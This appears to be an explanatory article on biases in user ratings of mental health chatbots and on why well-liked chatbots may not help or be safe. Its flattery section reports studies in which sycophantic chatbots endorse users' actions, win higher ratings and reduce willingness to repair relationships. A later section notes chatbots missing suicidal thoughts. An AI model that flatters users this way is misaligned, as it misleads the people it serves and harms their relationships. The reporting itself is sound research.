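Counsellors at a Swiss university invited students to try the Safespace chatbot and interviewed them about it afterwards. Of the 22 students who gave Pinna and colleagues feedback in their own words, 19 gave it to a counsellor. A student who thought the chatbot was useless would have had to say so to someone from the service that had recommended it. Some students did complain, mostly about technical faults, so politeness didn't suppress all criticism. But the interview notes can't show what students left out, and interviewing 200 students in the same way wouldn't solve that problem.

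Politeness, demand characteristics and social desirability bias could all have affected what the students said. A polite student may soften an opinion to spare the feelings of whoever is asking. Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can guess what the researchers hope to find, and a student can respond to them even on an anonymous form. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that protect one's own image, for example when a student hides how often they talked to the chatbot at night because it sounds lonely.

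### Politeness towards a computer

People tend to criticise a teacher more freely to someone else than to the teacher. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether this is also true when the teacher is a computer (described in detail in Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, followed by a 12-question test. The program told every student that they had answered eight questions correctly and praised its own teaching after each question, so the polite opinion was obvious. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten answered on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

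The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The reported test statistic implies an effect size of about d = 1.6, which is very large. With ten people per group, only effects above about 0.9 would have been significant, so chance may have exaggerated the result.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original scripts. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people.) Both groups averaged 5.7. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out anything like the original effect but not a small one. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers only while computers with any social behaviour were a novelty. Another possibility is that participants were equally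 polite on both computers because people now assume all devices share data online.

Studies of other devices have had mixed results. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried handheld computers or a smartphone, and listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Hoffmann and colleagues had 63 people talk to Max, a life-sized animated character. Ratings of Max's competence were higher when Max asked the questions than when people filled in a questionnaire in the same room, but ratings of friendliness and the other two qualities measured were not.

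People have more reason to be polite to a mental health chatbot than to a desktop computer, because the chatbot chats and often expresses concern. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still apply social rules to LLM-based chatbots, which are newer and send stronger social signals. But Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used text conversations to challenge the idea that people treat computers and humans alike. No study seems to have tested for this politeness directly by randomly assigning users to rate an LLM-based chatbot either inside the chat or somewhere else. Woebot's users rated their bond with it inside the chat, so if people are polite to chatbots, those ratings are probably too high.

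Moving the questionnaire to a separate web page takes almost no effort. Having another chatbot conduct the interview is riskier. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), a chatbot interviewer told one participant, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias", before asking its next question. The researchers found that the chatbot often voiced such opinions when acknowledging answers, though acknowledgments also make an interviewer seem attentive.

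### Pleasing the people who built it

Demand characteristics can have a much larger effect than politeness to a machine. In 2012 Nicola Dell and colleagues reported 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, in which people compared two pieces of technology. When the two were identical, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. They preferred the foreign interviewer's version even when it was obviously worse.

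Differences in status probably made the bias stronger in Bangalore than it would be among computer science students rating a classmate's chatbot. But many people who test mental health chatbots also depend on whoever is asking, as patients depend on a clinic or students on a lecturer. In the invented study of twenty students, the researcher might also be their lecturer, which could partly explain the mean score of 75.

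Keeping the researcher out of sight seems to help. In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five online survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the hypothesis made little difference to people's answers, even among those offered money to confirm it. The experiments were mostly about political opinions, and none involved a product or its inventor. Still, the two studies together suggest that people mainly want to please someone they have met.

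Researchers shouldn't introduce a chatbot as "our chatbot", and someone who didn't build it should collect the ratings. If there are two chatbots, participants shouldn't know which one the team made. The team can check how well these precautions worked by asking participants at the end what they thought the researchers hoped to find.

### Looking good and agreeing with everything

Social desirability matters most for questions about the user. People may understate their drinking, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, especially if an honest answer has consequences. The Safespace study excluded students who reported thoughts of self-harm, so a student who wanted to try the app had a reason to deny having such thoughts.

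Researchers can rarely check these answers, but Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau did so in 2008. They randomly assigned university graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form, asked them about embarrassing matters such as failed courses, and compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates who used the web form admitted more, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to the interviewer.

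Adding human touches to a questionnaire, such as pictures or a voice, doesn't seem to undo this advantage. Tourangeau and other colleagues tested this in two web experiments and a telephone study, each with more than 1,000 people, and found only one effect on socially desirable answers, which was very small. *It's only a computer* (2014) argues that people in clinical interviews should be less afraid of disclosing things to a virtual interviewer than to a human one. If so, a chatbot may be a good way to ask people about their symptoms, even though it is a poor way to ask them what they think of the chatbot.

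Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. In an American survey experiment published in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half the respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 60% agreed. They gave the other half the opposite statement, and about 57% agreed. If the two halves were alike, at least 17% of people (60 + 57 − 100) would have agreed with both.

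The tendency to agree with every statement affects a chatbot's score more on some scales than on others. Someone who agrees with everything gives a chatbot only 50 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale (SUS), but a good score on a home-made questionnaire with only favourable statements. If 17 of 100 people answer "agree" (4 out of 5) to every favourable statement and the other 83 average 3.0, the mean rises only slightly, to 3.17. Alternating favourable and unfavourable statements also causes mistakes, so it may be better to replace agree/disagree answers with choices written out in full, for example from "made me feel much worse" to "made me feel much better".

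People also use rating scales differently. Two users may have the same opinion of a chatbot, but one calls it "very easy" to use and the other "extremely easy". *Ratings are overrated!* recommends asking people to rank products instead, because each person then only has to be consistent with themselves. The paper cites comparisons in which rankings were more consistent than ratings and less affected by a tendency to favour whatever came last. However, ranking requires at least two chatbots, and people could consistently prefer one even if both were bad. Politeness can also distort rankings, as the Bangalore interviews show.

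### One good feature, and the first few days

A halo effect occurs when one feature that people like raises their ratings of other features. A chatbot with a charming cartoon face might get higher ratings for accuracy. The effect also works in reverse, so an ugly screen could lower ratings of good advice.

*Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people played a cooperative game through more or less polite versions of the same software. The more polite version was friendlier and offered more options. Players who used it thought both the software and their human partner were more polite. They also enjoyed the cooperation more and felt better able to communicate. The researchers accept that a halo effect might explain this, though politeness had no significant direct effect on satisfaction.

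A halo effect is hard to remove because respondents don't notice it. Questions about particular events, such as whether the chatbot ever forgot something important, are probably less affected than questions about general quality. Researchers can also measure the effect by changing one feature at a time. If a new cartoon face raises ratings of the same advice, the increase is the size of the halo effect.

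Novelty has a similar effect, but it wears off. Heyselaar describes research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it as a potential friend. Their ratings for intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation.

Technology also seems less novel as it spreads. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an earlier experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. People might have grown used to chatbots, though replications often find smaller effects for other reasons.

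The obvious remedy is to ask people more than once. Those still using a chatbot in week eight probably liked it in week one, so researchers should compare each person's later rating with their own earlier one.

### Remembering the product, and only watching it

People who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a month have to sum up dozens of conversations, most of which they have forgotten. *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* tested a simpler case, with 186 students and three products (a library website, a can opener and a digital timer). One group rated each product on the SUS straight after using it, and another answered by email two weeks later. The mean scores were 4 to 5 points lower after the delay, but none of the differences was significant.

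The researchers conclude that delayed ratings seem valid, but each difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a two-week delay could plausibly lower scores by almost 15 points or raise them by a few. Scores also varied more from person to person after the delay. For the website, the standard deviation was 26 instead of 21, so a study would need about 55% more people for the same precision. The students were also remembering only one short session. Summing up a month of mixed experiences with a chatbot is harder, and the latest conversation may influence the rating too much.

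Reminders can help people remember more accurately. The same paper cites work by Russell and Oren, who showed people screenshots of a web page they had used over the past month and found that their memories then matched the computer's logs well. A chatbot study could show people the dates and subjects of their conversations before they answer, or ask one question after each conversation. But frequent questions become a nuisance and may drive people away.

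The other two groups in the experiment rated the products without using them. One watched a video of someone else completing each task, and the other looked at the products for as long as they liked.

| Product | Used it | Watched a video | Only looked at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library website | 62 | 71 | 72 |
| Can opener | 43 | 82 | 65 |
| Digital timer | 39 | 59 | 60 |

Students who had only watched a video of the products or looked at them gave all three higher SUS scores, though the differences for the website weren't significant. The can opener's video, which showed someone opening a can at the first attempt, raised its score by 39 points. When the students who had only looked at the products then used them, their average scores fell by 13 points for the website, 24 for the can opener and 28 for the timer.

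Watching videos instead of using the products even changed their ranking. People who used the products liked the website best, while people who watched the videos preferred the can opener. Researchers who compare products through demonstration videos can therefore choose the wrong one. This matters for chatbots because it is much easier to show 200 people a recorded conversation than to have them all talk about their own problems. A recording in which the chatbot interprets every message correctly the first time is like a video in which the can opens at the first attempt. Researchers who have to use recordings should include typical failures and shouldn't compare the scores with benchmarks from people who used the product.

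### What the label "AI" does to a rating

Most of the biases described so far tend to raise a chatbot's ratings, but knowing that a reply came from AI usually lowers them. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak gave people who had described a difficult situation a reply from either a person or a language model, and separately varied whether they told them it came from a person or from AI. The language model's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI.

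Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same penalty in 2025, in nine experiments with 6,282 people altogether. All the replies came from AI, but people rated them as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Ratings of the "human" replies also fell if people suspected the writer had used AI to help. By contrast, Hlynsson and colleagues detected no effect of the label in their online therapy course, perhaps because many participants didn't believe the label, or because a weekly comment on homework matters less than a reply to a painful story.

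This penalty affects comparisons between chatbots and therapists. Here is an invented example with ratings out of 100.

| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 70 | 76 |
| Therapist's reply | 64 | 70 |

With honest labels, the chatbot and the therapist both score 70, because the chatbot's wording earns six points more than the therapist's but its label lowers its score by six. Researchers can separate these two effects only by testing all four combinations of wording and label, which requires deception and therefore participants who have consented to it.

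Ratings with the same label are more useful for improving the wording, but ratings with the true label are better for judging how a real service will feel to its users, because those users will know that they are talking to software.

### What cancels when people compare two chatbots

If a bias adds the same amount to two chatbots' scores, it doesn't affect the difference between them. Blinding makes equal bias more likely because neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know which chatbot is the new one or who made it.

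| Distortion | Usual effect on one chatbot's score | Effect on a blinded comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Raises it, if people are polite to chatbots at all | Mostly cancels |
| Demand characteristics | Raise it | Mostly cancel |
| Social desirability | Raises or lowers it, depending on the question | Mostly cancels |
| Agreeing with everything | Raises it if all items are favourable | Makes the difference look smaller |
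| Halo | Raises or lowers it | Remains if one chatbot is more attractive |
| Novelty | Raises early scores | Cancels if both are equally new |
| Faulty recall | Mainly adds noise, and may lower it slightly | Makes a real difference harder to detect |
| Watching a video | Raises it | May remain, and can change the winner |
| "AI" label | Lowers it | Cancels if both have the same label |

When two chatbots are compared, a bias that raises both scores cancels out less completely near the top of the scale. Suppose the chatbots would score 85 and 75 on the SUS without bias, and users' kindness would add 20 points to each. The first score stops at the maximum of 100 while the second rises to 95, so the difference falls from 10 points to 5.

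Blinding also fails when participants can guess which chatbot they have been given. In a trial of a new therapy chatbot against ChatGPT, for example, many participants will recognise ChatGPT and be used to it. Their ratings would then reflect novelty and guesses about what the researchers want, as well as the quality of the two products. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot avoids most of these problems.

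### When the developer runs the study

Companies and research groups often test their own chatbots, as in the bond studies of Woebot and Wysa. Pinna and colleagues list Safespace Research AG, which shares the chatbot's name, among their affiliations. Developers have good reasons for testing their own chatbots, since they have the users and the logs and can fix what goes wrong.

The best evidence on whether a manufacturer's sponsorship affects results comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Chatbot studies may differ, but they give researchers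 at least as much choice, because there are so many scales and comparison groups.

A developer's involvement in a study doesn't by itself show that the results are biased. The Limbic trial compared the app with a workbook, and McFadyen and colleagues published the result even though the app did no better at reducing depression. The Woebot bond study had no comparison group that could have produced a similarly unfavorable result.

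Different safeguards deal with different parts of the problem. Having an outsider collect the ratings reduces demand characteristics, but the company can still choose a flattering scale. In the studies of Clare, the company had no access to the research data, which protects the analysis but doesn't change who chose to use Clare.

Committing to a plan in advance probably has the largest effect. Some journals review a study's plan and agree to publish the result whatever it is. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 such papers in psychology with 152 ordinary ones. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the pre-reviewed papers and 96% of the ordinary ones. Researchers may submit riskier ideas for early review, so early review may not explain the whole gap.

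### People who never answer

Questionnaire results are also distorted because many of the people whose opinions matter are never asked. Of the 32 studies that Jabir and colleagues reviewed, 23 recruited healthy adults. A healthy volunteer may find a chatbot's cheerful message pleasant because they don't need its help, while someone who hasn't slept for three nights may find the same message unbearable.

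Students are easy to recruit, but they are used to typing, so their scores may be higher than other people's. The students who tried Safespace were already in counselling, which Pinna and colleagues think may have motivated them more to reflect on themselves. Before they had used the chatbot, 64% of the 42 who answered the first survey expected it to be helpful and 93% trusted it with their privacy. Surveys of an app's existing users select even more strongly for enthusiasm, because those people found, installed and kept the app.

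Dropout then removes more people, averaging 19% and reaching 56% in the shorter studies that Jabir and colleagues reviewed. Study length alone doesn't explain the losses, because three studies lasting four to eight weeks had no dropouts. Two studies that lasted more than eight weeks lost 35% and 9% of their participants.

Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 40 finish the study, with an average SUS score of 80. If the other 60 would have given it an average of 55, the true mean is

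(40 × 80 + 60 × 55) ÷ 100 = 65

The published score would be 80, well above average for software, although the true score would be slightly below average. The error equals the share of people missing multiplied by the gap in scores between those who finished and those who didn't, here 0.6 × 25 = 15 points. With the same gap, the error would be about 5 points at a dropout rate of 19% and 14 points at 56%.

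Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest means that the missing answers could have produced. The mean would be 32 if all 60 missing people had given the lowest possible score and 92 if they had all given the highest. With 19% missing, the limits are 65 and 84. These cases are extreme, but reporting them lets readers see how much of the result depends on guesswork.

Dropout can also bias a randomised and blinded comparison. Suppose half of all users would rate either of two chatbots 80 and the other half would rate either one 50, so each would average 65 if everyone responded. The first chatbot sends reminders, everyone finishes the study, and it scores 65. The second sends none and the dissatisfied half drop out, so it scores 80, 15 points higher than the first, even though users like the two equally.

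Payment and reminders get some of the missing people to respond. In a 2009 Cochrane review, Phil Edwards and colleagues found that offering money nearly doubled the odds that people would return a postal questionnaire. If payment had the same effect online, a completion rate of 40% would rise to about 55%, which means 15 more people in the example would answer. If they resembled the others who had left, the average would fall from 80 to about 73, which is closer to 65 but still too high.

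It is easier to ask for a rating in the first few days and to ask people one question as they leave. The early rating shows whether those who left already liked the chatbot less than those who stayed. If they did, researchers can give more weight to the answers of people who gave similar early ratings but stayed, although this can't correct for something that went wrong later. In an anonymous study like Safespace's, researchers could send everyone a reminder by keeping a separate list of email addresses that nobody could link to the answers.

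### Answers that nobody wrote

Online recruitment reaches some people who would never visit a laboratory, but some of the answers may now come from language models. In 2025 Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported that about a third of the participants they surveyed on a research platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Participants reported this use themselves, so the true share may be higher. The figure also covers only written answers, which take more effort than ticking boxes, so it may not apply to rating scales.

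Later in 2025, Sean Westwood built a program that uses a language model to complete whole surveys while keeping to an invented personality. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens. People who take paid surveys have a clear incentive to try it, since they are paid for every form they complete.

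Machine-written ratings would probably be too favourable. According to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), models answering personality questionnaires skew their scores towards traits people admire. Every model tested did this, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, and the larger and newer ones did it more. Rewording the questions made little difference. The study used personality questionnaires rather than product ratings, so it is only a guess that a model would be equally favourable to a chatbot it had never used.

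If 10 of 100 answers came from machines and averaged 90, while the 90 people averaged 75, the published mean would be 76.5. If two chatbots were compared and machines gave 10% of the answers in each group, a real difference of 10 points would shrink to 9. These errors are small compared with the effect of dropout, but they would grow in proportion to the share of machine answers.

Methods that make people more candid may not work on language models. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this bias by telling models to answer either honestly or so as to look good. They then built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements, with the two statements in each pair chosen to sound about equally good. The questionnaire is meant to get more accurate scores from models that researchers are knowingly testing, not to catch a model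 posing as a person.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tested another survey method, in which respondents judge invented cases with varying details instead of stating opinions about social groups directly. The method makes people's answers less socially desirable, but the researchers warn against expecting the same from language models. They found especially strong effects in models trained to follow instructions.

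Unlike pollsters, researchers studying a chatbot can require a real conversation before they accept a rating. They can match each questionnaire to a chat log and discard ratings from accounts that sent two messages in ten seconds. This stops people who skip the chatbot and have a model fill in the form, but a model can also hold the conversation for them. Recruiting through a clinic or university that knows its members is safer, and watching people use the chatbot in person is safer still. However, with a researcher in the room, people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

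## Whether good ratings indicate benefit or safety

Even if every user answered candidly, a questionnaire would show only what people thought of the chatbot. To learn whether a well-liked chatbot also helps people get better, or at least does them no harm, researchers have to compare its ratings with other evidence.

### Do satisfied users improve more?

Few researchers have checked whether good ratings indicate benefit or safety. Jabir and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, eight of which analysed user experience together with clinical outcome. Four of the eight found that a better experience went with a better outcome, three found no link, and one found a link with some outcomes but not others. "Experience" included satisfaction, working alliance and SUS scores, but also time spent in the app, so not all eight studies tested people's opinions.

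This tally is weak evidence either way. A study with 30 participants has only about a 36% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so three null results would be unsurprising even if the link were real. Some teams may also have reported only the correlations that were statistically significant. Thirty of the 32 studies measured both experience and health, but the teams behind 22 of those either never compared the two or didn't publish the comparison.

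Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, mostly report ratings alongside symptoms. In their 2026 review of 29 randomised trials of CBT chatbots, Gong and colleagues found an average effect of −0.55 on depression and −0.26 on anxiety, on a scale much like d. Users were generally satisfied. But the introduction to the same review cites 12 studies that found significant reductions in symptoms, 14 that found no significant improvement over a control group, and three that found a significant improvement in depression but not anxiety. Some of the 14 were probably too small to detect a benefit. If users tend to be satisfied in all three kinds of study, we can't use their satisfaction to judge which chatbots work.

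In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the chatbots in 11 trials on features such as emotional responsiveness, feedback and frequency of interaction. Chatbots that scored high on these three features kept more of their users, but the features had no consistent relationship with improvement in depression. The researchers suggest that different mechanisms may drive engagement and recovery. With only 11 trials, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They also report a P value of 0.01 for an overall effect whose 95% interval includes zero, so one of those figures must be wrong. Still, the same pattern appeared in the Limbic trial, where people used the app more than the workbook but improved no more with it.

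### Why a correlation can run backwards

Suppose a chatbot has no effect. A hundred people with low mood use it for a month, and 50 recover, as they would have done anyway. Because they feel well, they rate the chatbot 80 out of 100 on average, while the 50 who still feel bad give it an average of 60. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 15, the correlation between recovery and rating is about 0.55, which is stronger than most correlations in this field. Recovery caused the high ratings in this example, but a reader could easily conclude that people who got on well with the chatbot benefited from it.

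Researchers can partly deal with this by collecting ratings early, before most people have had time to recover, and checking whether the ratings predict later improvement. But expectation can still produce a correlation, because someone who is sure that a chatbot will help may both feel more hopeful and rate it highly as a result. Most of the Safespace students, for example, expected the chatbot to help before they tried it.

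A comparison group can separate these explanations only if it matches the chatbot group in everything except the component researchers want to test.

| Comparison group | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a waiting list | Recovery that comes with time | Expectation, attention, having something to do |
| A workbook or ebook | Time, the information given, some expectation | Whether people expected less from a book |
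| A chatbot that discusses something else | Time, attention, the pleasure of chatting | Whether people guessed which version was meant to help |
| The same chatbot with one quality changed | Almost everything except that quality | Whether either version is better than nothing |

Whichever comparison group they choose, researchers should ask all participants at the start how much they expect to improve. If the chatbot group expects to improve more, some of its advantage may come from that expectation.

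Many trials use easier comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* and found an average effect of 0.30, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.59. They excluded trials in which the comparison group also had a chatbot, so the 0.30 includes any benefit of chatting with friendly software about anything. That benefit may be large, since ChatGPT reduced depression almost as much as a purpose-built therapy chatbot in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

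In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. But their wellbeing at that point did not differ from the control group's, so the high rate of following advice did not indicate a benefit. The advice had also temporarily lowered wellbeing immediately after the conversation. The trial tested one conversation in the general population, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from longer treatment for people who are unwell.

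None of these comparisons shows whether liking a chatbot is itself good for people. To test that, researchers have to make a chatbot more likeable and see whether anything else improves. Several teams have done this by varying how flattering or friendly the chatbot is.

### Flattery

Language models often agree with users too readily or praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

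In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the live-chat participants' answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

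| What participants rated | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

A satisfaction questionnaire would have covered only the first four rows, and the sycophantic model would have scored better on all of them. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

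Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from AI and others that a person had written it. Participants gave lower ratings to the replies labeled as AI, but sycophancy influenced both groups about equally. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot had little influence.

These experiments have two weaknesses. The researchers heard only one side of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. There was also no neutral model, so people might have preferred the sycophantic one simply because the alternative criticised them.

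*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they reported being less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (averages of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as friends and family did.

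A fifth of a standard deviation is a small effect, and the researchers had registered this outcome as exploratory. They had also chosen topics on which flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. But a user experience study of the same chatbots would have clearly favored the sycophantic one. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

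Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and reports that users rated conversations more favourably than average if the chatbot risked weakening their control over their own beliefs or decisions. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, and most people never press either button. But companies can use such ratings to train their models, and a preference for flattery would then shape later versions of the chatbot.

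### Friendliness over several weeks

A chatbot can also get people to like it by behaving like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, apparent emotions and signs of personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the versions and asked them to talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

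| Measure | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

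The last two rows combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Their intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit of warmth. People liked the warmer versions more, felt slightly better after each conversation and missed them more, but were no healthier after a month. Everyone talked to some version of the model, so this comparison can't show whether a warm chatbot is better than none.

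Timing also affected the ratings. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. A single-session study, like most in the review by Pavão and colleagues, would have found only the 11-point gap.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because their sadness at parting grew while their liking for the chatbot fell. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They could have been sorry to lose the chatbot without being unable to stop using it.

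The subject of the conversations had an effect of its own. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional topics and the other half discussed politics. The emotional conversations were more likeable at first and led people to rely more on the chatbot, but emotional health was slightly worse in that group after four weeks, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, they had not got worse, while the people who discussed politics had improved. (The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, so this part is less certain.)

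In another trial, described in the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. If the groups were equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.4, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from the chatbot.

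Studies of people who already use such chatbots are less reassuring, but share the weakness of correlations between satisfaction and recovery. According to 404 Media, the same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using it for companionship had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. However, loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, and 63% of the original group did not answer the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for this.

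### What users are not in a position to judge

People can say whether advice was clear and kind, but they usually lack the knowledge to judge whether it was sound, which is often why they asked for it. The Oxford Internet Institute describes an experiment led by Andrew Bean in which language models often gave people a mix of good and bad information, and people struggled to tell which was which. Relief makes bad advice harder to recognize, as it did for the student who felt better after taking a chatbot's advice to stop riding buses.

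A missed crisis is even less likely to affect a rating. A user who hints at suicidal thoughts and gets a cheerful reply may be relieved that the subject went no further, or may never open the questionnaire. Even a score of 0 from that user would hardly change the average. If 41 others gave the chatbot 80 on the SUS, the mean would still be 78.

Olisaeloka and colleagues divided the results of one set of 21 studies of LLM-based chatbots between two papers. Their paper on user experience reported moderate to high usability, alliance and satisfaction. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots had missed suicidal thoughts and given inaccurate clinical information. The chatbots that failed may not be the ones that received the highest ratings, but the good ratings did not reveal the failures,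 and few of the studies monitored harm systematically.

Growing dependence on a chatbot is hard for users to notice in themselves because it can feel like enthusiasm. It can also raise scores on some scales. For example, a user who wants to open the chatbot more and more often will agree more strongly with the first SUS statement, which can add up to 10 points to the score.

Other people and other records can answer these questions better.

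| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | Clinicians who read transcripts without knowing which chatbot wrote them |
| Did the chatbot miss a crisis? | Staff who search all conversations, and test messages written to imitate a crisis |
| Did anyone come to harm? | Adverse-event records that include people who dropped out |
| Is dependence growing? | Repeated questionnaires, usage logs, and a follow-up after access ends |
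| Did health improve? | Symptom measures in a trial with a suitable comparison group |

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers record all of them because they can't tell at the time which ones the treatment contributed to. This is routine in drug trials, but only four of the 203 instruments that Jabir and colleagues counted in chatbot studies measured adverse events.

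Reading every transcript takes a lot of time, so some teams have software do the first check. Luettgau and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings by doctors, career coaches and counsellors, and had it block harmful replies before participants saw them. Their later review of the flagged replies found that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. But because each conversation contained many replies, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply without the filter. None of them reported harmful content, but the filter had already removed it.

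People still need to check such a filter. The team's filter was 96% accurate in tests, but if it wrongly flagged 4% of safe replies, 10,000 replies containing nine harmful ones would produce about 400 false alarms. The 0.09% also excludes any harmful replies the filter missed, because the team reviewed only flagged replies. Clinician review is limited too, because clinicians disagree with one another and can't read conversations that researchers have promised to keep private, as in the Safespace study.

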